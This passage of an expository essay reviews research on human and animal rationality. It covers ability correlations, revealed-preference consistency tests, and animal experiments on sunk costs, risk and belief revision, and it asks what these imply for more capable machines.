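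Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on it, the cause was plainly a shortage of time. They gave people five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. Another saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The first four numbers multiply to 1,680 in descending order but only 24 in ascending order, so both groups seem to have calculated as far as they could and then adjusted too little. Any agent that had to stop early and extrapolate could make a similar error.

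In another experiment, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. Samuels and colleagues report median estimates of 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The subjects knew that the number was random, and they had no long calculation to cut short. A theorist might still attribute the effect to the effort of thinking, but would need evidence of that effort from another task.

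None of the four famous problems requires much computation either. The selection task has 16 possible answers, and the Linda problem requires comparing two statements. A brain that can follow a conversation or play a passable game of chess has ample capacity for both. If the subjects understood the question, they either lacked the right procedure or did not recognize that it applied, and running the same procedure faster would not have corrected their answers.

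## Whether more able people come closer to the standard

A few of the students in Wason's early experiments chose the right two cards, and some of the Stanford graduate students avoided the mistake about Linda. If the people who succeed are also more intelligent in general, greater intelligence may bring an agent closer to the normative standard, which would be some reason to expect the same of machines. The psychologists Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden wrote in 1991 that nothing supported the view that people with more mental capacity would choose as the standard prescribes. Researchers can't test this directly by increasing someone's mental capacity, but they can compare people who already differ in ability.

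### Four defences of a wrong answer

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the best-known comparison of this kind in 2000. They named two camps in the debate over human error. Meliorists think people reason badly in systematic ways and want to improve human reasoning. Panglossians, named after Voltaire's optimist Dr Pangloss, think people are largely rational, so when people fall short of the standard, they tend to fault the standard or the experiment.

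A Panglossian can defend a wrong answer in four ways, which Kahneman jokingly compared to a lawyer's pleas of temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, judicial error and entrapment. Stanovich and West proposed that each defence predicts a different pattern of scores.

| Defence | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The subject had a random lapse of attention or memory | Mistakes on one task do not predict mistakes on another |
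| The task needs more computation than the subject can manage | More able people come closer to the standard |
| The experimenter applied the wrong standard | More able people come no closer to it, or depart from it more |
| The subject reasonably understood the question differently | More able people share the subject's reading |

Random lapses cannot explain most of the errors. Students who did badly on one reasoning task tended to do badly on others, with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. Stanovich and West then compared scores on the tasks with results on the SAT, the American university admissions test, which they used as a measure of cognitive ability. They tested about 180 students in one experiment and 530 in another. In the table, a positive correlation means that more able students came closer to the standard.

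| Task | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is misleadingly believable or unbelievable | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Selection task | 0.39 | – |
| Judging the strength of an argument regardless of one's own opinion | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Trusting a large survey over one vivid story | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Judging from a table of cases whether two things go together | – | 0.24 |
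| Testing one possible cause at a time | – | 0.22 |
| Not judging a decision more harshly because a better outcome is easy to imagine | – | 0.21 |
| Not judging a decision by its lucky or unlucky result | – | 0.17 |

In the second experiment, a combined score for the seven tasks correlated 0.55 with SAT scores. Ability therefore matters, but it accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the combined score and 3% to 22% on single tasks. Some students of below-average ability gave the standard answers. Among students in the top quarter for ability, 56% still made the mistake about Linda and 82% failed a selection task that did not involve permissions.

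Part of the remaining variation seems to come from how people use their ability. After Stanovich and West removed the part of each score that ability could predict, what was left of the scores on different tasks was still related, both across tasks and to answers on questionnaires about thinking style, such as how willing people were to consider evidence against their beliefs.

### Using ability to choose the standard

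Stanovich and West also argued that these correlations can help decide which standard is right. They built on a 1974 suggestion by Paul Slovic and Tversky that people who understand a sound principle better should be more willing to accept it. If more able people understand a problem better, their answers are a clue to which answer is correct. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on nearly all others, so it would be very odd if the best performers on other tests systematically got these problems wrong.

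On three of the famous problems, this argument favours the Meliorists. Of 150 students who answered the Linda problem, the 29 who avoided the mistake scored an average of 82 points higher on the SAT than the 121 who made it. In a selection task about destinations and transport, the 17 students who chose correctly averaged 1,270 on the SAT, compared with 1,187 for the other 197. Students who gave the same answer to both versions of the disease problem also had higher ability than those whose answer changed with the wording.

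Some Panglossians had already accepted this kind of test. Norman Wetherick, a critic of the selection task, wrote in 1971 that the task would be worth investigating if the people who solved it proved more intelligent, but that he had seen no evidence of this. Stanovich and West also noticed that Panglossians question the standard only when most people violate it. When most people give the expected answer, no Panglossian proposes a different standard that would make them wrong.

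Ability made much less difference when the selection task was about the drinking age, and almost none when it was about a shop's rule that a manager must approve large sales. Stanovich and West explain this by distinguishing fast, automatic thinking, which interprets a problem in light of its context, from slow, effortful thinking, which can set the context aside to apply a rule. Both lead to the right cards in the drinking problem, so slow thinking helps little. In the Linda problem they lead to different answers, and more able people are more likely to override the fast one.

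Results on base rates, meaning how common something is in the first place, are a problem for this argument. Stanovich and West gave students a version of the Harvard disease problem, about a positive test for a rare illness. Students who put the chance of illness above 90% had higher ability than those who put it below 10%. By Stanovich and West's reasoning, this casts doubt on applying Bayes' rule to the problem. But their version specified that the person tested was picked at random, so simple counting gives 2%, regardless of how the more able students answer. When Stanovich and West removed the phrase "false positive rate", the pattern partly reversed, which suggests that the wording had misled the more able students.

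### The commentators' objections

The psychologist Jonathan Baron objected that a standard needs support from analysis, and that consensus, even among experts or clever people, is no substitute. He thought differences in ability were useful instead for finding out which errors education might correct. Peter Ayton compared the method to an election with votes weighted by IQ. He also offered another explanation for the correlations, that people with more mathematical education may be more likely to read an ambiguous question mathematically, which does not make the other reading wrong. Adam Goodie and Cristina Williams thought the method was circular, because tests of ability themselves measure reasoning.

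Baron's objection is right wherever the standard can be proved. The conjunction rule would be true even if every able person broke it, and the disease problem shows that able people can favour the wrong answer. The correlations are more useful when people dispute how to read a question, which no theorem can settle. Even then, a reasonable misreading may reflect poor reasoning. The philosopher Jonathan Adler pointed out that people may read "probable" as "plausible" because they only weakly grasp the difference.

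### Biases that ability barely reduces

Some biases hardly vary with ability. The clearest case is myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and claims in favour of what one already believes. In 2007 Stanovich and West asked more than 1,400 university students to rate factual but contentious claims about smoking, alcohol, religion and differences between the sexes. They then measured how far groups such as smokers and non-smokers disagreed about the relevant claim. Across eight comparisons, they found very little evidence that the gap was smaller among more able students.

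A gap between the groups could arise without anyone reasoning badly, because people who doubt that smoking is harmful may be more likely to take it up. It is still striking that the more able students on the two sides were hardly closer to agreement than the less able ones.

The 2007 result seems to conflict with the correlations of 0.36 and 0.37 for judging arguments regardless of one's opinion. The instructions probably explain the difference. Students judging arguments were told to set their opinions aside, and the more able students were better at it, but nothing in the 2007 study prompted participants to try. An agent might therefore be able to reason impartially but seldom do so.

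Overconfidence on general-knowledge questions is also almost unrelated to ability. So is the false consensus effect, in which people who hold an opinion estimate that it is more common than other people do. This effect may not be an error, which would explain why ability makes little difference to it. Suppose a student starts by considering every possible level of support for a proposal in her class, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. If she supports the proposal herself, that is evidence that others do too, and by Bayes' rule she should raise her estimate from 50% to 67%. If she opposes it, she should lower her estimate to 33%.

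### The revealed preference test

Each of these tasks requires the experimenter to decide in advance which answer is right. Economists can avoid this by using a revealed preference test, which checks whether a set of choices could have come from maximising a single stable utility function, whatever the person likes.

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on rice and beans, and the prices change between weeks.

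| Week | Rice per kg | Beans per kg | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 kg of rice, 4 kg of beans | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 kg of rice, 2 kg of beans | $8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and had $2 left over, so her choice implies that she prefers the first. In week 2 she could have bought the first basket and had $2 left over, so she appears to prefer the second. If she always prefers more food to less, no stable utility function fits both choices. With more weeks of data, the test also covers longer cycles of contradictory choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of such choices contains no contradiction, some utility function fits all of them.

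Almost everyone makes a small slip eventually, so Afriat also proposed an efficiency index that grades violations. It treats basket x, bought at prices p, as preferred to basket y only if

e × (p · x) ≥ p · y

where p · x is the cost of x at those prices. The index is the largest e between 0 and 1 at which no contradiction remains. The shopper scores 0.8, because if both her budgets shrink to $8 she can no longer buy the other basket and have money left. Had she bought 3 kg of rice and 3.5 kg of beans in week 1, and the reverse in week 2, each basket would have cost $9.50 in the other week and she would have scored 0.95.

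### Consistency in a Dutch population

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) applied this test to the choices of 1,182 adults and found that people who choose more consistently tend to be wealthier. The subjects came from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a subject divided points between a blue and a red account. One round might allow 100 points in blue, 50 in red or any mixture on the straight line between them. The computer then picked one account at random, and the subject earned the points in it. Each subject was paid for one randomly chosen round, at €0.25 a point.

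The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a subject's contradictions. Choi and colleagues report in their appendix that 23% of subjects had no violations and 45% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for being close enough to consistent.

| Group | Average index |
|---|---|
| Low education | 0.863 |
| Medium education | 0.881 |
| High education | 0.899 |
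| Aged 16–34 | 0.920 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.843 |
| Simulated subjects choosing at random | 0.659 |

People at every level of education were far more consistent than chance would predict. The gap in consistency between people with low and high education was only about a quarter of the standard deviation among individuals, and less than half the gap between the youngest and oldest groups.

The link with wealth is more impressive. Choi and colleagues compared households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures. Households had 15% to 19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency. This difference changed little after allowing for past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness. The experiment cannot prove that consistency made anyone richer, but it suggests that the test measures something that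 matters outside the laboratory.

Scores on the efficiency index do not simply reflect intelligence. Of the subjects, 467 also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. The correlation between this test and the efficiency index was only 0.19.

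A perfect index does not require much intelligence either. Someone who always puts the same number of points in each account will score 1, and so will someone who puts everything in blue. The second policy is bad because, when the choice is between 100 points in red and 50 in blue, anyone following it gives up an equal chance of twice the money. To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues combined each subject's choices with a mirror image of them, made by swapping the accounts and their prices, and the average index fell to 0.733.

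### Extrapolating to machines

The evidence somewhat supports the idea that more capable machines will come closer to the standard. Universities admit students from a narrow range of ability, so the SAT correlations are probably weaker than they would be in the whole population. But the trend has been observed only in people, and extending it beyond the human range requires knowing what causes it. If able people do better because they can hold more steps in mind, a machine with more working memory might do better still. But if they do better because they studied statistics, how well a machine does depends on what it has learned.

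The trend also differs by task. Extending it to machines would predict that they respect the conjunction rule in the Linda problem but ignore base rates in the original disease problem. Myside bias shows hardly any trend with ability. Mental abilities tend to rise together in people, but they need not do so in machines. A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to answer a question about Linda. Testing a machine directly is safer, and the revealed preference test makes this possible because it requires only a record of choices.

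Neither the tasks in the SAT table nor the revealed preference test covers the independence axiom, so a person could pass them all without maximising expected utility. Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against independence in the Allais problem. Their subjects found the argument against it at least as convincing and tended to keep their original choices. Other studies of the axiom had more mixed results.

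## Experiments comparing humans with other animals

In some experiments other animals come closer to the normative standard than people do, and in others they make much the same mistakes. We would expect neither result if greater intelligence always brought an agent closer to that standard. Comparing species is harder than comparing students of different ability. A researcher can explain a task to a person but has to train an animal, nearly always rewards it with food, and seldom has more than a dozen animals to work with.

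### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a reward, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who only wants to maximize her own reward should accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount allowed. People rarely play this way. Proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the reward, and responders refuse about half of all offers below 20%.

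Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007) tried a simplified version with 11 chimpanzees in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*. Two animals faced a pair of trays, each holding ten raisins that the experimenter had already divided into a share for each animal. The proposer pulled one tray halfway. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it, so that neither could. One tray always gave eight raisins to the proposer and two to the responder. Depending on the version, the other tray held an equal split, a 2–8 split, another 8–2 split, or all ten for the proposer.

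Proposers usually took eight raisins for themselves, even when they could have offered five. Responders accepted nearly every offer that gave them any raisins, regardless of what else the proposer could have offered. When Armin Falk and colleagues gave people the same choices in 2003, responders refused the 8–2 split 44% of the time if an equal split had been available, but only 9% of the time if the alternative was for the proposer to keep all ten.

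The chimpanzees behaved more like the textbook agent in this game, which is selfish, but an expected-utility maximiser need not be selfish. A person who would rather punish a stingy partner than gain two dollars maximises her utility by refusing the offer. The game therefore gives better evidence of what the two species want than of how well they choose. It is also unclear how much the chimpanzees understood, because responders accepted more than half of the offers that gave them nothing. In 2013, Darby Proctor and colleagues ran a version with tokens and found that chimpanzees proposed equal splits more often when they needed their partner's agreement, although no partner ever refused.

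### Pigeons and the Monty Hall problem

The Monty Hall problem, named after an American game show host, starts with a prize behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining one. Most people stay with their first choice, usually because they think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize.

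Contestants in the Monty Hall problem should switch doors. In 300 games, the first choice is right about 100 times, and switching then loses. In the other 200 or so games, the first choice is wrong, so the host has to open the only other empty door, and the one he leaves closed hides the prize. Switching therefore wins about two thirds of the games. This depends on the host knowing where the prize is. If he opened one of the other two doors at random, he would reveal the prize in about 100 of those 200 games, and in the games that remained, the two closed doors would be equally likely to hide the prize.

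Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, gave the problem to six pigeons, with three lighted keys as the doors and grain as the prize. After the first peck, one of the other keys went dark and the bird chose between the remaining two. On the first day the pigeons switched on about 36% of trials, and by the thirtieth day on about 96%. University students who played a similar game for 200 trials only went from about 57% to 66%. An agent that switches on a share s of trials can expect to win this share of them:

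s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/3

At their final switching rates, the pigeons win about 65% of trials, close to the maximum of 66.7%, and the students win about 55%. The students ended up switching about as often as switching wins, which loses them more than a tenth of the available prizes compared with always switching.

The pigeons had a month of practice, far more than the students, and nothing suggests that they worked out the probabilities. When Herbranson and Schroeder changed the rewards for staying and switching, the birds changed their choices accordingly. They learned which key brought more reward, which is enough to meet the standard in a game that repeats hundreds of times but would not help a pigeon that could play only once.

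### Chimpanzees in competitive games

Christopher Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, tested chimpanzees against a more demanding standard, the equilibrium predictions of game theory. Two chimpanzees each chose left or right on a touch screen. The matcher earned food when their choices were the same, and the mismatcher earned food when they differed. A predictable player will lose, so both have to mix their choices. At equilibrium, neither player could earn more by changing how often it chooses each side.

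Suppose the matcher earns three pieces of apple when both choose left and one piece when both choose right, while the mismatcher earns two pieces for any mismatch. If the mismatcher chooses left with probability q, the matcher earns an average of 3q by choosing left and 1 − q by choosing right. At equilibrium, the matcher has no reason to favour either side, so 3q = 1 − q and q = 1/4. The mismatcher should therefore choose left a quarter of the time, although its own rewards are the same on both sides. By the same reasoning, the matcher should choose each side half the time, even though a match on the left earns it three times as much as a match on the right.

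Six chimpanzees, in three pairs of mother and offspring, made choices at very close to the predicted rates in three such games and adjusted when the rewards changed. Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Guinea, stayed further from equilibrium and responded less to the changes. The people did not know their opponents' rewards at the start and could not talk, which made the conditions more equal than in most such comparisons. But the chimpanzees lived at a research institute and had years of experience with touch screens. Their average rates also don't show how they chose, since an animal that gradually favours whichever side has recently brought more rewards could come near the equilibrium without thinking about its opponent's strategy.

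### Monkeys that take a shortcut

In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility in an optional-switch task*, Julia Watzek, Sarah Pope and Sarah Brosnan (2019) taught 22 capuchins, 7 rhesus macaques and 56 people to select a striped square, then a dotted square, then a triangle to get a reward. The experimenters then began to show the triangle from the start, so that participants could skip the squares and select it right away for the same reward. About 70% of the monkeys took this shortcut the first time they could, but only one person did, and 61% of the people never took it.

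The sequence may have taken more effort for the monkeys than for the humans. Watzek and Brosnan (2020), in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, suggest that monkeys abandon a trained strategy more readily because they find it harder to learn and carry out. Two extra clicks take students almost no effort, and students who have just learned a rule may assume that the experimenter wants them to follow it. That assumption doesn't explain everything, because some people kept to the full sequence even after watching a video of the shortcut.

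### Capuchins at market

Much of the evidence for human-like biases in animals comes from capuchins, whose last common ancestor with people lived more than 30 million years ago. For *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), the economist Keith Chen and colleagues taught capuchins to exchange metal tokens for food with human traders. *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* (Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos, 2008) reports that the monkeys bought more of a food when its price fell. This is weak evidence of rational choice, for the reason Becker gave. A monkey that spent its tokens at random would also get more of a food once each token bought two pieces of it. A revealed preference test needs choices that a random buyer would probably get wrong.

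In the next test, which was better, one trader always showed and gave one piece of apple. Another showed two pieces and gave either one or two, with equal chances. The monkeys preferred the second trader, who never gave less than the first and gave more about half the time.

Chen and colleagues then had both traders give an average of 1.5 pieces. One trader showed one piece and half the time added another, while the other showed two and half the time took one away. The capuchins gave about seven in ten of their tokens to the trader who sometimes added a piece. When both traders gave one piece, the capuchins preferred the trader who had shown one to the trader who had shown two. Chen and colleagues concluded that capuchins judge outcomes against reference points and are averse to losses, as prospect theory describes in people.

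In *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys* (2008), Alan Silberberg and colleagues proposed instead that the monkeys were avoiding delay, since a trader who has to remove a piece takes longer to hand over the food. Their own experiments with monkeys and people fitted this explanation. The Yale group later reported that capuchins gamble more when traders present the options as losses than as gains, and Watzek and Brosnan accept that result and similar ones in macaques and starlings. The Yale result supports a role for the reference point but does not remove the timing problem from the 2006 experiments.

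### The endowment effect

People often value a thing more once they own it. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people who had received an object such as a mug asked about twice as much for it as buyers would pay. Lakshminaryanan and colleagues looked for this endowment effect in five of the Yale capuchins. They first found a fruit and a cereal that each monkey bought about equally often with tokens. Then they gave each monkey 12 pieces of one food, which it could eat or trade for the other. The table gives the share of the 60 pieces that the monkeys traded in each condition.

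| Food the monkey had | Food the trader offered | Share traded |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Cereal | 1.7% |
| Cereal | Fruit | 15% |
| Fruit | Marshmallow treat | 93.3% |
| Cereal | Marshmallow treat | 81.7% |
| Fruit | Cereal and one oat | 5% |
| Cereal | Fruit and one oat | 21.7% |
| Almond in its shell | Shelled almond | 23.3% |

If owning a food made no difference, the monkeys should have traded about half of it in the first two rows. The marshmallow treat showed that they knew they could trade food. The oat was meant to compensate for the effort of trading, because every monkey had earlier traded a token for a single oat. The almonds tested impatience, since cracking a shell takes longer than trading.

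These controls are thoughtful but not decisive. A token is useless except for trade, so the amount of oats needed to get a monkey to trade one measures the effort of handing it over but not the risk of giving up food already in hand. The almond result also varied sharply between monkeys, with four keeping nearly all their almonds and the fifth trading all 12. Earlier work found that chimpanzees were similarly reluctant to trade food but showed little reluctance to trade toys, so the effect in apes may have more to do with eating than with ownership.

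### Cups, gambles and great apes

Apes can also change their attitude to risk when only the layout of a gamble is different. Lacombe, Brocard and colleagues (2022), in *Rationality and cognitive bias in captive gorillas' and orang-utans' economic decision-making*, let three gorillas and five orang-utans choose between a safe cup with two pieces of food and a gamble on a prize that was usually larger. In one layout, the gamble was a single cup that was sometimes empty, and the apes had to learn the odds from experience. In the other, the experimenter hid the prize under one of several cups, so the number of cups determined the odds. A prize of four pieces under one of two cups is worth two pieces on average, the same as the safe cup.

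In both layouts the apes gambled more often when the prize or the chance of winning rose, as they should. But they gambled on 39% of trials with the single cup and 78% with several. The layout seems to have affected them much as the wording of the disease problem affects people.

Part of the difference may come from apes sometimes picking cups at random. An ape that always picked at random would gamble 67% of the time with one safe cup and two risky ones, 75% with three risky cups, and 80% with four. Random picking cannot explain all of the apes' choices, because it would make them gamble most when their chance of winning was lowest, and they did the opposite. Still, if they picked carelessly on some trials, the second layout would make them look fonder of risk than they were. Training took each ape between one and ten months, and four other apes lost interest before it ended.

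Rats can be drawn to bad gambles too. Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues (2014), in *Nonhuman gamblers*, describe a task in which rats choose between a small certain reward and a large uncertain one. If the large reward is five times the size of the small one, both options give the same amount on average when the chance of winning is 20%. When the chance is lower, the small reward gives more on average, yet rats may keep choosing the large one, especially if a light that normally accompanies food also flashes when they lose.

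### Unwanted extras and decoys

Adding food to an option should not make the option less attractive to an animal that can leave the extra food uneaten. D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, tested this on 12 capuchins, each of which chose between a favourite food alone and the same food with a less preferred one. An animal shows the selective-value effect if it has no preference between the two options, as if the less preferred food were worth nothing.

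| Second food | Time between trials | Median share of choices for both foods | Monkeys with no clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as the favourite | 10 seconds | 89.9% | 1 of 12 |
| Much worse than the favourite | 10 seconds | 61.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Nearly as good as the favourite | 30 seconds | 91.7% | 0 of 12 |
| Much worse than the favourite | 30 seconds | 72.5% | 5 of 12 |

As a group, the capuchins preferred more food in every condition, but some individuals did not, and a group average would have hidden them. The effect of time suggests a sensible motive, since eating a poor food takes a few seconds and a monkey that expects another chance at its favourite in ten seconds may not want to still be chewing. The number of monkeys with no preference for more food is uncertain, because each monkey made only about 60 of these choices per condition and one with a weak preference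 could easily have been counted as having none. D'Onofrio and colleagues suggest that such choices may be biologically rational even where they look economically irrational, a distinction the biologist Alex Kacelnik also draws.

Other animals have gone further and preferred the favourite food alone. D'Onofrio and colleagues list rhesus macaques, dogs and pigeons as examples, though the pigeons did this only when not hungry.

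A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one already available, and it should not affect the choice between the others. Sharoni Shafir, Tom Waite and Brian Smith (2002) tested this in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees and gray jays*. The jays chose between tubes with raisins at different depths, and the bees between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the sugar solution inside. In both species, adding an unattractive third option changed the relative preference between the original two.

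An agent with one stable utility function would not respond this way if everything else stayed the same, but in experiments with food, the animals' hunger may change. Animals that face different sets of options can eat different amounts, and a hungry animal may reasonably value a large, distant meal differently than a full animal would. This problem does not arise when people choose between imaginary cameras or flats, because their choices do not affect how hungry they are.

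### The dispute over sunk costs

A sunk cost is time, money or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. It is the same whatever an agent does next, so it should not influence the decision, but people often let it. This mistake is also called the Concorde fallacy, after the airliner that continued to receive public money after decision-makers had recognised it as a commercial disaster.

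In *The sunk cost and concorde effects*, Arkes and Ayton (1999) reviewed the evidence on animals and found no unambiguous case of the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue something because of what has already been invested in it. They also found that young children were less prone to the effect than adults. This would make sense if people learn a rule against waste and apply it too widely, because animals and young children would not have learned the rule.

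*Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes a later experiment in which pigeons had an even chance of getting food after 10 pecks, and otherwise needed 40, 80 or 160. They could start a new trial at any time. A pigeon that had pecked 10 times without success should have quit, because it needed at least 30 more pecks to finish, while always starting again at that point would take an average of only 20 pecks per reward. Pigeons often persisted, but Watzek and Brosnan report that this sunk cost effect disappeared when a change of colour told the birds that they had passed the first 10 pecks. The pigeons may just have been unsure how far they had got. In *Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task*, Wikenheiser and Redish (2012) reported the effect in rats that ran around a circular track with three feeders.

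*Sensitivity to "sunk costs" in mice, rats, and humans* (Brian Sweis and colleagues, 2018) compared 32 mice, 10 rats and 65 people on closely matched tasks. The rodents visited four "restaurants" with different flavours of food. At each one, the pitch of a tone indicated a delay of between 1 and 30 seconds. The animal could skip or accept the offer, and could still leave at any time after accepting. People made the same choices about short videos, with a download bar showing the delay. All the subjects had limited total time, so waiting for one reward left less time for others.

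The crucial comparison is between animals that have the same time left to wait but have already waited for different lengths of time. An animal that has waited 5 seconds of a 15-second delay has 10 seconds left, and so does one that has waited 15 seconds of a 25-second delay. In all three species, those that had already waited longer were more likely to stay to the end.

*Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (Ott, Masset and colleagues, 2021) showed that this pattern can arise even when agents ignore the past. Its example is an economist who queues for coffee. She joins a very long queue only on days when she badly wants coffee, so a sample of her long waits comes mostly from those days. This is attrition bias, a distortion that arises when the cases that drop out of a sample differ from those that remain.

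Suppose the longest an animal is willing to wait is 16, 20, 24 or 28 seconds, depending on its mood, and it accepts any shorter delay. With 10 seconds left, a distraction lowers this limit by 8 seconds, and the animal leaves if the new limit is below 10.

| Willingness at the start | 15-second offer | 25-second offer | Willingness after the distraction | Would it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | Accepts | Skips | 8 seconds | No |
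| 20 seconds | Accepts | Skips | 12 seconds | Yes |
| 24 seconds | Accepts | Skips | 16 seconds | Yes |
| 28 seconds | Accepts | Accepts | 20 seconds | Yes |

If the moods are equally common, the animal completes 75% of the 15-second waits it accepts and 100% of the 25-second waits. It only ever compares its present willingness to wait with the time remaining, even though the longer investment appears to have made it more committed. Ott and colleagues simulated a million trials of a more realistic agent, whose willingness varied around 18 seconds at the start and then drifted at random. The simulation reproduced the pattern that Sweis and colleagues had reported. In the version published in *Science Advances*, Ott and colleagues (2022) still hold that the behaviour needs no sunk-cost mechanism.

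The researchers behind the original experiments replied twice. In *Sunk cost sensitivity in mice, rats, and humans on the Restaurant Row and WebSurf tasks*, Redish, Sweis and colleagues (2021) simulated the model under the conditions of several other experiments and rejected it as incompatible with the data. In *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) made the simulated agents accept every offer, so that eager agents were no longer overrepresented at the start of long waits. The apparent sunk-cost effect was just as strong. They also tried 36 settings of the model's two sources of noise and found no linear relation between the strength of attrition and the size of the effect. They argued that the effect arose because the agents became less likely to quit as time passed, which they regard as sensitivity to sunk costs by definition.

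Accepting every offer removes only one of the two filters that Ott and colleagues described, which weakens this argument. Willingness also drifts during the wait, and agents whose willingness drifts down tend to quit, so those still waiting after 15 seconds are disproportionately those whose willingness went up. Redish and colleagues measured attrition only in the agents' initial willingness. An agent can also become less likely to quit over time without taking the past into account.

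Their comparison with real animals is more damaging, because the model could match the size of the effect in mice and rats only by mispredicting how often they quit when they had just begun to wait. Redish and colleagues also found that the effect appeared mainly when an animal had accepted a delay longer than it usually tolerated, which suggests that the animal was reconsidering a mistake. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* reports that the effect vanished in people when a second task distracted them from the countdown. The time that animals spent deciding whether to accept an offer had no such effect. The model of Ott and colleagues also predicts this, because willingness in the model starts to drift only after acceptance, so the finding supports neither side.

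The evidence therefore counts against one simple model but does not establish that time already spent makes animals persist. The same difficulty affects *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, which compares how often mice finished a series of lever presses after different numbers of presses, because the mice decided when to give up. A better experiment would randomly assign animals to wait either 5 or 15 seconds, with no way to leave, and then let them choose whether to wait 10 more. Eager and reluctant animals would be equally common in both groups, so any difference in their choices would have to come from the initial wait.

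### Monkeys that keep going

Watzek and Brosnan's 2020 experiment avoids part of this problem because it includes a point at which quitting is plainly better. Monkeys used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. The reward came after 1 second of tracking in half the trials, after 5 seconds in a quarter and after 7 seconds in a quarter. A monkey that quits whenever no reward comes after 1 second needs an average of 2 seconds of tracking per reward, while one that finishes every trial needs 3.5. Thirteen of the 26 capuchins and 6 of the 7 macaques that began training completed it.

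Capuchins and macaques both tracked the target for far longer than they should have, and macaques persisted more. When the background changed colour to signal a long trial, the odds of finishing a 5-second trial fell by more than half for capuchins but by only about a fifth for macaques. Uncertainty about the remaining work thus explains some of the persistence, as in the pigeons, but not all of it. The monkeys also quit more often as testing went on.

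It is harder to say whether the monkeys persisted because of what they had already invested. Training had rewarded them for tracking the target for up to 8 seconds, so they may have persisted out of habit, although Watzek and Brosnan found no link between the length of a monkey's training and how often it finished. The researchers also found that monkeys with the same time left were more likely to finish if they had already tracked for longer. The attrition objection applies to this comparison, since the monkeys still tracking late in a long trial were the ones that had not given up earlier.

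### Chimpanzees weighing evidence

Most of these experiments concern choice, but *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), reports five experiments on belief. Between 15 and 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda took part in each. A chimpanzee received evidence about which of two boxes held food, chose a box, then received evidence for the other box and chose again. Seeing food through a window in the box counted as strong evidence, and hearing a rattle when the experimenter shook the box counted as weak evidence.

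Suppose that seeing food in a box makes it 20 times as likely as the other box to be the right one, and that hearing a rattle from a box makes it 3 times as likely. If a chimpanzee sees food in box A and hears a rattle from box B, then by probability theory the odds are 20 to 3 in favour of A, a probability of about 87%, regardless of which evidence came first. A chimpanzee should therefore keep its choice if it saw the food first and change it if it heard the rattle first, as the chimpanzees tended to do.

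The chimpanzees could have chosen the box with stronger evidence by following a crude rule, such as trusting their eyes over their ears, so later experiments tested whether they were doing more than that. When the experimenter took away the box with the strongest evidence, the chimpanzees preferred the box with weak evidence to one with none. They responded more to a new piece of evidence, such as the sound of a second piece of food dropping in, than to a repetition of the first rattle. They also changed their minds when they learned that their evidence was worthless, for instance because a stone had made the noise or the food in the window was only a picture.

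The results fit a formal model of rational belief revision better than they fit any single shortcut, though a set of several learned rules is harder to rule out. The chimpanzees also had an easier case than the smokers and non-smokers who judged claims about smoking, because they wanted the food wherever it was and had no reason to hope for one box over the other.

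## What the comparison between species shows

Pigeons learn to switch doors in the Monty Hall problem more reliably than students do, but adding a useless third option can change what jays and honeybees choose, as it can with shoppers. The animal experiments therefore don't put species in any simple order of rationality. Stanovich nevertheless argued in 2013 that other animals largely satisfy the axioms of rational choice while people often do not, because of the complexity of human thought. The more usual explanation for human error is limited computing power. If Stanovich is right, a machine with far more computing power than a brain could still make less coherent choices than a pigeon does.

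### Why a simpler mind might be more consistent

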